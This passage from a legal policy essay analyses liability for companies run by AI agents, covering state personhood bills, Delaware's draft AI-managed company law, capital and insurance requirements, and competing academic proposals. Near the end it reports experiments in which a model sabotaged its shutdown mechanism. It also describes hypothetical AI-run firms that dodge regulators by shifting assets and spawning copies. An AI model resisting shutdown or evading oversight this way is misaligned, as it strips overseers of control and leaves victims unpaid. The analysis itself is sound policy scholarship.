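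Another provision in the bills might help victims more than the piercing clauses. It makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for harm from the system. Owners include any company that controls the system or exercises authority over it. If Y's engineers directed Z's flying agent, Y would itself be an owner, and the pedestrian could sue it without piercing the corporate veil. The provision does not mention carelessness, so a court might read it as strict liability. But that reading would make the bills' separate clause on negligent supervision largely unnecessary, which suggests that the drafters had not settled the question.

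None of these bills appears to have become law. Ohio's bill had a third committee hearing in November 2025, according to the Ohio Legislature, and the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page showed no committee approval as of April 2026. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current General Assembly ends on December 31, 2026.

Both Missouri bills, which would have applied from August 28, 2026, have almost certainly failed. The state's regular session ended in May, and Missouri does not carry unfinished bills over to the next session. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the legislation as pending on June 29.

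### Bans on AI personhood

Other states have passed simpler laws under which an AI system cannot be a legal person. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to the Regulatory Review. Tennessee seems to be the fourth. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed the state's bill in April 2026. The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending two months later, but its listing was probably out of date. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) confirms that the legislature had passed the bill by April 20, and a Tennessee bill becomes law without a signature unless the governor vetoes it.

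Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but there is no sign that it became law. Legislators in South Carolina and Washington have also proposed bans. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws are premature while AI's moral status is uncertain. That is a reasonable concern about how people should treat AI systems, but it is barely relevant to who pays when one causes harm.

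Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer, which has no rights. His comparison also helps explain why these laws do not prevent AI-run companies. A company can own a hammer and a house, even though the hammer cannot own anything. Likewise, a company can use an AI agent to make its decisions while the company itself owns the property, signs the contracts and owes the damages.

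Idaho's statute, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities. Someone in Idaho could still use Bayern's method to bind an LLC to an AI agent's decisions, because the method doesn't require the state to recognize the AI as a person.

The bans rule out a version of the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. A defendant in Idaho cannot claim that its AI is a separate legal person that should pay for its own mistakes, but the defendant can still put the AI in a company with only $1,000 in assets.

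The Ohio and Missouri bills would go further and prevent anyone from appointing an AI as an officer, director or manager. Manfred's company is apparently an Ohio LLC, so if Ohio's bill had been in force, the company could not have made Manfred its manager. Manfred's developer could still have taken the title himself and approved whatever Manfred decided. The victim would then at least have had a named human to question or sue for carelessness. But the bills do not require a manager to have enough money or insurance to pay for the harm, and someone willing to be the named manager of a hundred such companies may own very little. Delaware's draft bill would instead let an AI agent manage a company openly.

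## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI agents

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which must have an AI agent as its manager. A single owner, the "member", would supply the company's money and take its profits. Legislators in Ohio and Missouri, by contrast, tried to stop companies from appointing AI managers.

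A state resolution asked Delaware's AI Commission to write such a law by January 2026, according to Delaware News. Quinn (2026) reported on November 19, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had introduced the draft in the General Assembly. The June text still seems to be the latest version. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to take up the draft in 2027, and it would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it creates a new tax.

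At first, AICs would exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state waives some of its rules. A committee with ten voting members, chaired by the Secretary of State, would decide who gets in. Each test could last two years, and the whole law would expire three years after enactment. The committee could exempt a participant from Delaware regulations and licensing rules if the responsible agency agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. The draft does not prevent the committee from waiving insurance requirements.

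### The bargain over capital

The member has to put enough money into the AIC and keep enough there. In return, people harmed by the AI agent generally cannot collect from the member's other property. An AIC is "adequately capitalized" on a given date if it meets five conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they come due.
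- Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which may or may not become payable.
- It holds cash, or short-term securities nearly as safe, at least equal to that minimum.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum, but the draft does not specify a figure, a method for choosing one, or whether every AIC would have the same minimum.

These conditions are much stricter than the rules for an ordinary LLC. Unlike the LLCs that Crawford recommends, an AIC could also pay its member only what it did not need to remain adequately capitalized. This rule is weakened because the AI agent can decide to make a payment, and the member has to return an excessive one only if the member knew that it broke the rule. A member who never looked at the accounts might therefore keep the money.

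The draft gives an AIC's member the same limited liability as the owner of an LLC, along with further protection. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, a victim cannot make the member pay solely because the AIC was the member's instrument or agency law would make the member its principal. The stranger in the opening example might have used both of these arguments against the firm behind the $1,000 company.

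If the AIC did not have enough capital at that moment, the member loses this additional protection. To hold the member liable, the victim still has to prove agency or pierce the veil, which Delaware courts rarely allow.

### Gaps in the shield

The member of even a well-funded AIC is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law", or if it let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. For example, if an AIC registers to resell office furniture and its agent starts trading cryptocurrency with other people's money, a member that receives monthly statements should have noticed and could owe those people their losses. This rule gives members a reason to watch their agents, but also a reason to describe the company's purpose as broadly as the committee will accept.

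Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. The draft law contains several grounds for doubt, most importantly that the member remains liable under other law for its own conduct. The member chooses the AI agent and can change its training, so a victim can argue that it did so carelessly. If the victim wins, the member owes full damages, however much capital the AIC had.

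The exception for willful violations may also be broader than it sounds. The draft defines willful violations to include cases where the person "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, and in some contexts it counts the managing AI agent as a person. A victim could therefore argue that the agent's lawbreaking was willful and that the member used the AIC to commit it. The member would answer that owning a company is different from using it to break the law. The member's reading seems better, but a court would have to decide.

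The draft handles intent better than the Ohio and Missouri bills, under which nobody can attribute an intention to software. A Delaware court would presume that the agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. For a model trained on much of the public internet, the presumed knowledge could include almost every published safety warning.

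A customer could use these presumptions to prove that an AIC had deceived him. But they apply to the agent and the company rather than the member, so they make it easier to win a judgment without increasing the money available to pay it.

The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but only the member can sue in the AIC's name. To enforce these duties, the member would have to sue itself, unless a receiver or bankruptcy trustee took over.

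### A $20 million fire

Suppose the Secretary sets the minimum at $1 million. An AIC that inspects roofs has $1 million in cash, a drone worth $5,000, and no debts. Its assets must exceed the minimum, so it would not qualify with the cash alone. The drone crashes and starts a fire that does $20 million of damage to nearby homes. The homeowners can collect about $1 million from the AIC, or 5% of their losses.

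The homeowners could argue that the AIC never had "sufficient capital" for a business that can burn down a street. The member would reply that the Secretary had decided $1 million was enough, much as Judge Fuld treated the insurance minimum for taxis. That reply is weaker here because the draft lists sufficient capital and the minimum amount as separate conditions. Even if the homeowners won this point, they would still have to prove agency or pierce the veil.

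Another provision could help the homeowners much more. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. After the fire the AIC owes $20 million, so it needs more than $21 million in assets to be adequately capitalized. Read literally, the draft requires the member to add about $20 million, which would pay the homeowners in full.

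However, the draft also protects the member from the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", if its only connection to those debts is being the member. A duty to add $20 million looks a lot like liability by way of contribution. The draft does not explain how the two provisions fit together, so the homeowners' recovery depends on how a court reconciles them.

| How a court might read the duty | Member adds | Homeowners collect |
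|---|---|---|
| Cover all liabilities and the minimum | About $20 million | $20 million |
| Restore the minimum once | $1 million | About $2 million |
| Make up only a shortfall from before the fire | Nothing | About $1 million |

Requiring the member to restore the minimum could still make the member pay the homeowners in full. The homeowners would take the new $1 million, the AIC would fall below the minimum again, and the member would have to put in another $1 million. Twenty such payments would cover the whole debt, so a court that wanted to limit the member's loss would need a reason to stop after the first.

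The text favors the literal reading, since it counts all liabilities and lets creditors enforce the duty. The homeowners could add that the member would owe the money to the AIC rather than to them, and only because of a specific capital rule. But this reading would leave an AIC's owner with less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC, which is unlikely to be what the drafters wanted. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was for owners not to be "automatically liable" for the company's debts.

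A Delaware judge would probably prefer to read the law as making the member cover only a shortfall that existed before the accident, because that reading gives each provision some effect. If the AIC had held $400,000 in cash when the fire started, the member would owe the missing $600,000. The legislature could clarify this with one sentence, and should do so before anyone forms an AIC. Otherwise a firm could join the sandbox believing it was risking $1 million when it was risking $20 million.

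The homeowners might get less than $1 million, because the AIC can pay the member's legal costs in advance if the member promises to repay any costs the member turns out not to be entitled to. If the member had already spent $200,000 of the AIC's money on its defense, $800,000 would be left.

### When the member is also a shell

The literal reading helps the homeowners only if the member has $20 million. The definition of a member includes an individual, but only entities organized in Delaware can apply to the sandbox. Anyone else who wants an AIC must therefore own it through a Delaware entity, which can be an LLC with no other business.

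As a partial safeguard, the draft requires an applicant to prove that it is adequately capitalized itself, apparently by the same five conditions, so an LLC would need its own $1 million as well as the $1 million for the AIC. But the draft does not require the LLC to keep its money after applying, so it could pay the $1 million to its owner once the committee had approved the test. If the homeowners then sued to enforce the duty to add capital, they would be suing an empty company, and would have to pierce its veil or undo the payment as a fraudulent transfer. The committee could prevent this by requiring the LLC to keep enough money throughout the test, or by demanding a guarantee from its owner.

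The member might also sell the AIC. It has to sell the whole interest to somebody eligible to be a member, and the buyer takes on all of its obligations. The draft does not address whether the seller stays liable too. If the seller does not, a rich member could transfer an AIC with a large claim against it to a poor buyer, as oil companies have sold old wells to buyers that could not afford to plug them.

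The draft does not prevent one member from owning many AICs. A firm has to file a separate application for each innovation it wants to test, so the drafters apparently expected some firms to have several. Each AIC must have at least $1 million in cash, so a hundred would need $100 million and would owe $100,000 a year in state tax. A hundred Wyoming LLCs cost about $10,000 to form and need no capital, so Carlton's method of dividing up a fleet would be far more expensive with AICs.

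But the homeowners could still collect only from the AIC whose drone started the fire. If the minimum is the same for every AIC, the operator could save $99 million by putting all hundred agents into one AIC, with the managing agent running the rest as subagents. Victims of all hundred agents would then have to be paid from the same $1 million. A minimum that rises with the number of agents, or with the risk of their work, would remove this advantage.

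An AIC may not be the member of another AIC, which prevents an agent from building a simple chain of AICs. But an AIC could still form an ordinary LLC, and that LLC could become the member of a second AIC. In the sandbox, the committee could refuse such an application. The gap would matter more if Delaware later let anyone create an AIC by filing a form. Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move AICs out of the sandbox and into ordinary state law if the tests go well.

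### Protection for customers and for strangers

During the trial, an AIC may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, not an individual. An AIC could sell to a hotel chain, for example, but apparently not to a tourist. Before dealing with a business, the AIC has to disclose the member's name, the liability shield, the end date of the test and how to complain. The committee also has to check that the applicant can protect counterparties if the test fails.

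These rules suit voluntary creditors such as the hotel chain, but a homeowner whose house burns down gets no notice. Applicants must describe the risks to people who are not counterparties, but the committee does not have to check that those people will get paid.

An AIC must notify counterparties that the shield applies "solely in connection with a transaction involving the innovation". A homeowner who had no transaction with the AIC could argue that the shield does not cover her loss. If a court agreed, Delaware would have limited liability for an AIC's contracts but not for its torts, which is close to what Hansmann and Kraakman proposed in 1991. But the phrase describes what a notice must contain, and the section that creates the shield has no such limit, so a judge might well decide that the drafters had worded the notice loosely.

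The draft does more to help a stranger find out whom to sue. The public certificate that creates an AIC names its member and describes its business. The AIC's registered agent must keep contact details for a human representative and send any lawsuit to both that person and the AIC. If the AI agent ignored a lawsuit, its owner would therefore be more likely to hear of it before the case was lost. The AI agent must also record every action it takes, which would give the stranger much of the evidence that Srinivasan wants companies to keep.

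Quinn points out that many of the records companies send to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. A homeowner could not use a public-records request to learn what fire risk the company had described in its application, though she might get the document from the company during her lawsuit. If the member is an LLC, the public certificate identifies the LLC but not the person who owns it.

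### The case for AICs and who is making it

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main case for the draft in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They think a ban on companies run by AI would fail, because the technology already exists and the activity would move abroad or to anonymous networks that no court can reach. A recognized company would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The sandbox would let Delaware study these companies under supervision and shut down any that misbehaved.

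Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, told the committee's June meeting that AI agents were already making transactions with no one clearly accountable when things went wrong. That is true of an agent with only a crypto wallet and a false identity, but most commercial agents have a user or an LLC that victims can sue. Compared with an ordinary LLC, an AIC offers victims more money and better records but takes away some of their arguments against its owner.

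The warning about activity moving abroad is also partly an argument against the draft. An operator who would leave the country to avoid a ban might also leave to avoid depositing $1 million, or could stay and form an ordinary LLC. An AIC will attract firms that want a legally recognized AI manager, a waiver of some regulation or a firmer shield, and that have the money to pay for it. These are probably not the firms most likely to leave victims unpaid. Even a successful sandbox could therefore provide little evidence about operators who would never have applied.

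The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* identifies Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez as the people who set out the proposal in public. Both have an interest in it. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework and could gain business if AICs become common. Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee, appoint two of its other members and set the minimum capital.

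Delaware would earn money from AICs. Each would pay the state $1,000 a year, and company taxes and fees already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". This doesn't make the argument for AICs wrong, but the official who sets the capital minimum would also be responsible for attracting companies to the state, and a high minimum would discourage registrations while protecting strangers. It would be better for an independent body or a formula in the statute to set the minimum.

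Representative James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor about the plan on October 26, asking for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI programs, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. His criticism is strongest for accidents that harm strangers, because the case for the AIC is based mostly on the needs of commerce between businesses.

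### Argentina's company without an owner

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes his proposal in the Financial Times for a "non-human corporation", run by AI agents or robots, that would need no human shareholder, owner or director.

Under Delaware's draft, an AIC that loses its member has to dissolve. This affects whether claims against the company can be paid, because the member supplies the first capital, has to add more in at least some cases, and is liable for fraud. A company without an owner has nobody to do any of this. As with Bayern's company without members, profits might build up because no owner would withdraw them. But these profits would be smallest in the company's first months, when its agent had the least experience. A law that allowed ownerless companies would therefore need to require more capital or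 insurance from the first day than Delaware's draft requires of a company whose member can add money later.

Roman law also let a slave owner limit his losses. Enslaved people could not own property, but a master could entrust one with a fund, called a *peculium*, to trade with. If the slave failed to pay for goods, the seller could sue the master only up to the value of the fund, plus anything the master had gained from the deal. But the master owed the full debt if he had authorized the transaction, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop and the debt arose from its business. For a theft or injury by the slave, he had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. The cap therefore limited only the claims of people who had chosen to trade with the slave, while Delaware's shield seems to limit strangers' claims too. The member of an AIC also appoints an AI agent to run a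 business, which is close to putting a slave in charge of a shop, where the Roman master lost the cap.

### How much capital an agent needs

A regulator usually sets a capital or insurance requirement by looking at past losses. Companies managed by AI agents have almost no past, and Delaware's trial would not produce enough of one. Suppose thirty AICs each run for two years without a serious accident, which makes sixty company-years. Now suppose that each really had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year. The probability of a clean record would be

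0.95^60 ≈ 0.046,

or nearly 5%. A perfect trial would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the annual risk was below 5%, but it could not show that the risk was below 1%. If an accident does $20 million of harm, a 5% risk means an expected loss of $1 million a year for each company. To rule out a risk of 0.1% with the same confidence, Delaware would need about 3,000 company-years without an accident.

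Even that calculation depends on the agents staying the same, since a clean record before an update may be little evidence of how an agent will behave afterward. The draft lets a member change its agent's "structure, abilities, and training", and the member has to amend the operating agreement only if the change would make the agreement's summary of the agent incorrect.

Agents can also fail at the same time. Suppose a thousand AICs use the same model, and a newly discovered flaw causes fifty of them to do $20 million of harm each in one week, for a total of $1 billion. An insurer that had expected fifty unrelated accidents over many years might not be able to pay. Car insurers rarely have this problem because most car accidents are unrelated.

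One way to choose an amount of capital without data on past losses is to limit what the agent can do. If an agent can spend at most $10,000 a day and a person checks its account every week, it can make at most $70,000 of bad payments before someone notices, so $70,000 of capital would cover them. The operator could earn a higher limit by adding capital or checking more often. This works well for agents that buy supplies or pay bills, and services such as Meow already let owners set daily limits. It does not work for an agent that flies a drone or breaks into a computer system, because the harm it can do depends little on how much it can spend.

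Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law cannot close the accountability gap alone, and that the law must ensure funds are available when agents handle financial transactions or pose significant risks. Delaware's draft sets a minimum for every AIC, whatever its work. A candle shop and a company that flies drones could face the same $1 million requirement, which would be too high for the shop and too low for the drone company. The "sufficient capital" condition could correct this, but a court would usually apply it only after an accident.

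### What insurers will cover

The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but does not require it. A policy also doesn't count toward the minimum, which must be in cash or near-cash assets. These rules are a poor choice for rare, large losses. If the roof-inspection company has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $20 million fire, its expected loss is $100,000 a year. If an insurer charged twice that, the company would pay $200,000 a year, and the homeowners would collect $20 million after a fire instead of $1 million. Under Shavell's model, insurance is preferable in such a case if the insurer can observe how much care the member takes.

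Such a policy may be hard to buy. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims that arise from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professionals. A company may pay for liability insurance and discover after an accident that the policy does not cover its AI agent. A law that required insurance would have to specify that the policy cover the agent's acts.

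Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer can test the tool beforehand and base the price on the results, which partly makes up for the lack of data on past losses. But if a tool was expected to give wrong answers 5% of the time and does so, it has performed as expected, so a person harmed by one of those answers might not benefit from the policy.

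Directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which pays when someone sues the people who run a company, also fits AICs badly. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC arguably "an entirely new challenge" for these insurers. An AIC's manager is software that has no personal liability, so an insurer would have to decide whether to cover the company, the member or the human representative, and whose carelessness to ask about on the application form.

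Nuclear power once posed a similar problem. When the United States opened the industry to private companies in the 1950s, a reactor accident could have done enormous damage, and insurers had no record of past accidents. In 1957 Congress required operators of large reactors to buy as much insurance as the market offered, which was $60 million, and promised up to $500 million of public money on top. It later replaced most of the public money with a pool that operators must pay into after a serious accident. Today each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and operators would have to contribute more than $150 million to the pool for every reactor they run.

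Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear plant. He laughed, said "fair enough", and added that he did not think any company would try it. AICs could still copy the nuclear industry's pool. If a hundred of them each promised to contribute $200,000 after an accident, the other ninety-nine would give the victims of the fire $19.8 million. With the first company's own $1 million, that would cover the whole loss.

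The pool would work only if the money was available when an accident happened. A utility cannot easily abandon a reactor, but an AIC with few assets could dissolve as soon as it received the bill. Members would therefore have to pay in advance, or a solvent parent or insurer would have to guarantee their contributions. A flaw shared by many agents could also exhaust the pool in a week. As with the Texas fund for abandoned wells, careful companies would pay for careless ones unless companies with riskier agents had to contribute more.

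These requirements depend on finding someone who will comply with them. An agent that trades from its own crypto wallet, with no traceable owner, will not apply to a sandbox or join a pool. Regulators could still forbid the businesses it needs, such as exchanges, cloud providers and online marketplaces, to serve an agent that could not prove it had insurance or a deposit. Software could stop the agent from withdrawing the deposit while a claim was pending. A victim could collect from a $10,000 deposit without identifying the owner, but she would get no more than that, and the owner could fund another agent the next day.

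## Whether to register AI-run companies or prohibit them

Delaware's draft would let a firm put an AI agent in charge of a company, subject to requirements for capital, records and supervision. Two papers disagree about whether the law should allow such companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think governments may eventually have to require one for every capable AI agent. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) calls a company run by AI a "machine corporation", or M-corp. Hoel and Aguirre want every AI system to stay under human control. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

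### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had used default passwords to get onto other people's networks, including a defense contractor's. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

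Thin identity means knowing which human is behind an AI's act, much as banks check who owns an account. Until a court knows whose agent acted, it cannot consider whether that person was careless. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist being traced, since anyone who uses agents risks being sued over them.

Thick identity means knowing which AIs share the same goals, so that a penalty affects the ones that caused the harm. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and a court always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does, so the court has to tell them apart. But if both twins are content as long as either one prospers, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the court has to punish both.

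Thin identity isn't enough, because the owner may be abroad, dead or judgment-proof. Even a careful, wealthy owner cannot review every decision an agent makes without losing most of the benefit of having one. Arbel and colleagues compare the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. The law punishes the employee and not only the store, because he knows his own plans and can most easily abandon them.

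Outsiders can't easily tell which AIs share a goal. An agent may combine several companies' models, replace its parts while it runs, or exist for only a few minutes. Two programs can also behave alike while pursuing different goals. The A-corp is meant to avoid this problem by having courts identify the company instead of the AIs.

### Keys, tokens and limited liability

An A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

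The AI manager would hold a secret digital key. Whoever has the key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens, which are limited permissions for subagents. One token might let a subagent read network settings but not change them, and another might allow spending of up to $100. A supplier's software only needs to check that the token is genuine and covers the purchase, not whether the buyer is the same AI it dealt with yesterday. Businesses already control their employees' access to office software in this way.

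Every act done using the key or a token would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that a driver was using the company van for personal business. An A-corp could not make that argument about a subagent, because the law would recognize only the company.

This rule works well for contracts, since a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no valid token. But an agent that breaks into a network will not present a token to its victim, and a pedestrian hit by a drone has no chance to ask for one beforehand. Arbel and colleagues say that without the digital certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. For injuries, the law would need a broader rule, perhaps one that also attributes an act to the A-corp whose money or computers the agent was using.

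The owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues argue that veil piercing, agency law and claims for an owner's own negligence already cover many cases in which a human could have prevented the harm. Where nobody could have prevented it, they think making the owner pay would deter nothing. They also expect limited liability to attract people who might otherwise run agents anonymously. Arbel and colleagues would accept easier veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed that owners were paying too little.

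But in Shavell's model, an owner who has to pay for the harm is also less likely to take on a dangerous job.

### Giving an AI something to lose

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can deter AIs directly, based on what they call the "resource constraint thesis". Almost any goal takes money or electricity, and an AI cannot run without computing power. If AIs get these resources through an A-corp, a court can make their goals harder to reach by taking the A-corp's assets. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to avoid causing harm, whether or not it feels anything.

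They expect the same pressure to produce thick identity. A manager may lose the company's money if it gives its key to an AI with different goals, so managers will test and audit subagents before giving them the key. Managers that choose badly will run out of money, and their companies will close. The surviving A-corps should therefore be those whose most powerful AIs share the same goals.

Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal consequences change. This is some evidence that models can take penalties into account, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to real lawsuits, which may take years to produce a penalty. An agent that will finish its task tonight loses nothing if a court takes the company's assets next year, so the argument that penalties deter agents applies best to long-running ones.

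Market selection is also an unreliable way to make companies obey the law, because it removes companies that lose money, including careful ones, and spares those that break the law without getting caught. Human owners can also weaken the incentive by withdrawing the profits every month, which leaves the AIs little to protect and victims little to collect.

### Nobody to imprison

Hoel and Aguirre object to M-corps mainly because there is nobody to imprison when one breaks the law. According to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026), they argue that an M-corp faces a fine or dissolution at worst, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

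Suppose breaking a rule earns $1 million and carries a 20% chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $600,000, so a company that considers only money breaks the rule. A human manager might refuse because they could go to prison. The government could raise the fine above $5 million, but that would not deter a company with $100,000.

Many AI-run companies have a human who could go to prison. An owner who tells her agent to commit fraud, for example, commits a crime herself. The objection that no one can be imprisoned is strongest where the company has no owner, the owner is hidden, or the owner honestly did not know what the agent was doing.

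Hoel and Aguirre also imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows DAOs, and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets within the regulator's reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. *Human Indignity* (2018) had described a simpler version, a "suicidal corporation" that would carry out any goal for its creator, legal or not, and then cease to exist.

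Nobody seems to have documented a case like this, but parts of it are familiar. Trucking companies reopen under new names, and owners move assets after someone sues. Courts can respond with successor liability and fraudulent transfer law, but each remedy requires a plaintiff to find the next company and sue it. That becomes hopeless if software can form companies faster than she can file claims.

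Markovic lists what Hoel and Aguirre want instead:

- Every company that a jurisdiction charters or lets operate would need at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does.
- A national registry would give each AI agent an ID, much like a license plate, tied to a human supervisor.
- The law would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read, and developers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm.
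- Updated anti-money-laundering standards could cut M-corps off from banks.

Both sides want public records that lead from an agent to a human. But Hoel and Aguirre require that human to control the company, while an A-corp only needs a human owner.

Arbel and colleagues would reply that no human can supervise every decision of a busy agent, and that punishing someone for harm she could not have prevented may be unfair as well as useless. Hoel and Aguirre could reasonably answer that if nobody can control what a company's agent does, perhaps the company should not be doing that work yet. This answer is persuasive for an agent that flies drones over crowds, but much less so for one that orders candles, where a spending limit gives most of the protection that supervision would.

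Argentina's plan for companies without human directors may be less radical than it sounded. According to legal commentary reported by The Next Web (2026), the draft keeps a "human floor", under which a director who configures or supervises an AI system remains answerable for what it does.

### What an extra company would have to cost

A public register of A-corps will be of limited use if each operator creates thousands of them. Arbel and colleagues answer that each new company costs money to register and fund, and that splitting a business makes it harder to run. They note that AT&T has not formed millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But software can handle the extra paperwork, and by 1958 one New York fleet had divided its taxis among 150 corporations.

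Whether cost discourages splitting depends on how much an operator saves by it. Suppose a business needs $1 million of assets and runs a hundred agents. Each agent has a 0.1% chance a year of causing more than $1 million of harm. If one company owns everything, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%,

so the owner expects to lose about $95,000 a year. If each agent has its own company with $10,000, an accident costs the owner only $10,000, and the expected loss falls to about $1,000 a year. Splitting saves about $94,000, or $950 for each of the 99 extra companies. It is therefore profitable unless an extra company costs more than $950 a year.

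| Each agent's yearly chance of a serious accident | Yearly cost per extra company at which splitting stops paying |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | About $100 |
| 0.1% | About $950 |
| 1% | About $6,300 |

A flat fee does the most to discourage splitting among operators whose agents cause the least trouble. Forming a Wyoming LLC costs roughly $100, a one-time fee that discourages splitting only when the agents are very safe. The $1,000 a year that Delaware would charge an AIC is just enough in the middle row and far too little in the last.

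A capital requirement can do better, and a fairly low one can be enough to stop a business with valuable assets from dividing them. Suppose money held in these companies earns five percentage points less than it would elsewhere. In the middle row, requiring each company to hold $28,500 instead of $10,000 would make splitting unprofitable, even with no registration fee. The owner would then prefer a single company, and a victim could reach its full $1 million.

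Registering an AI-run company does little for victims when the company owns almost nothing. Victims need a rule that makes the company hold capital or insurance based on the harm its agents could do.

The costs have to be higher still to stop Hoel and Aguirre's disposable companies, whose operators expect to lose them. If a fraudulent company makes $500 a week and regulators take twenty weeks to close it, creating and losing it would have to cost more than $10,000. If regulators could close it in two weeks, the cost would only have to be more than $1,000. The law can therefore require less capital if regulators act faster. The company must also be unable to withdraw the capital, as with a cash bond for an oil well.

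### Copies that carry on elsewhere

Taking a company's assets may not deter the AI that runs it if copies of that AI can continue the same work in other companies and the AI doesn't mind which copy prospers.

Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance increased in every model that had already shown some. Some models may therefore act as though a shutdown matters less when copies survive. These were older models responding to a few sentences in a prompt, so the result is only a hint about how an AI would respond to losing a company.

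The problem remains even if an AI treats every dollar its copies hold as its own. Suppose copies with one shared goal run a hundred A-corps, each holding $50,000. One company can earn $200,000 by breaking the law and send the money to the others, with a 50% chance of a $500,000 court judgment. The court can take only the $50,000 left in that company, so the expected loss is $25,000 and breaking the law is profitable. If the court could treat the whole group as one agent with $5 million, it could collect the full judgment, and the expected loss of $250,000 would exceed the gain.

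Arbel and colleagues' theory therefore requires courts to hold the whole group liable. Limited liability prevents this unless a judge finds that the hundred companies are in effect one business. A judge could feasibly find this when one person owns them all. But when the companies have different owners and the AIs cooperate because of how a developer trained them, the judge would have to decide whether the AIs share a goal, which is the question the A-corp was designed to avoid.

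Arbel and colleagues say their proposal works whether or not an AI cares about its copies, "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp". Hoel and Aguirre's scenario begins with copies that aren't contained this way, so the disagreement depends heavily on whether governments can keep copies inside registered companies. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a government could require registration for access to American markets and computing power. This should work with large cloud providers, but it will work less well for models that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

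*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) is more optimistic about corporate status, arguing that AIs inside corporations raise no special problem of control because the state can already dissolve a corporation whenever it chooses. The state can dissolve the corporation and take away its name and property, but the software may still be running on someone else's computer.

### Limited rights for AIs

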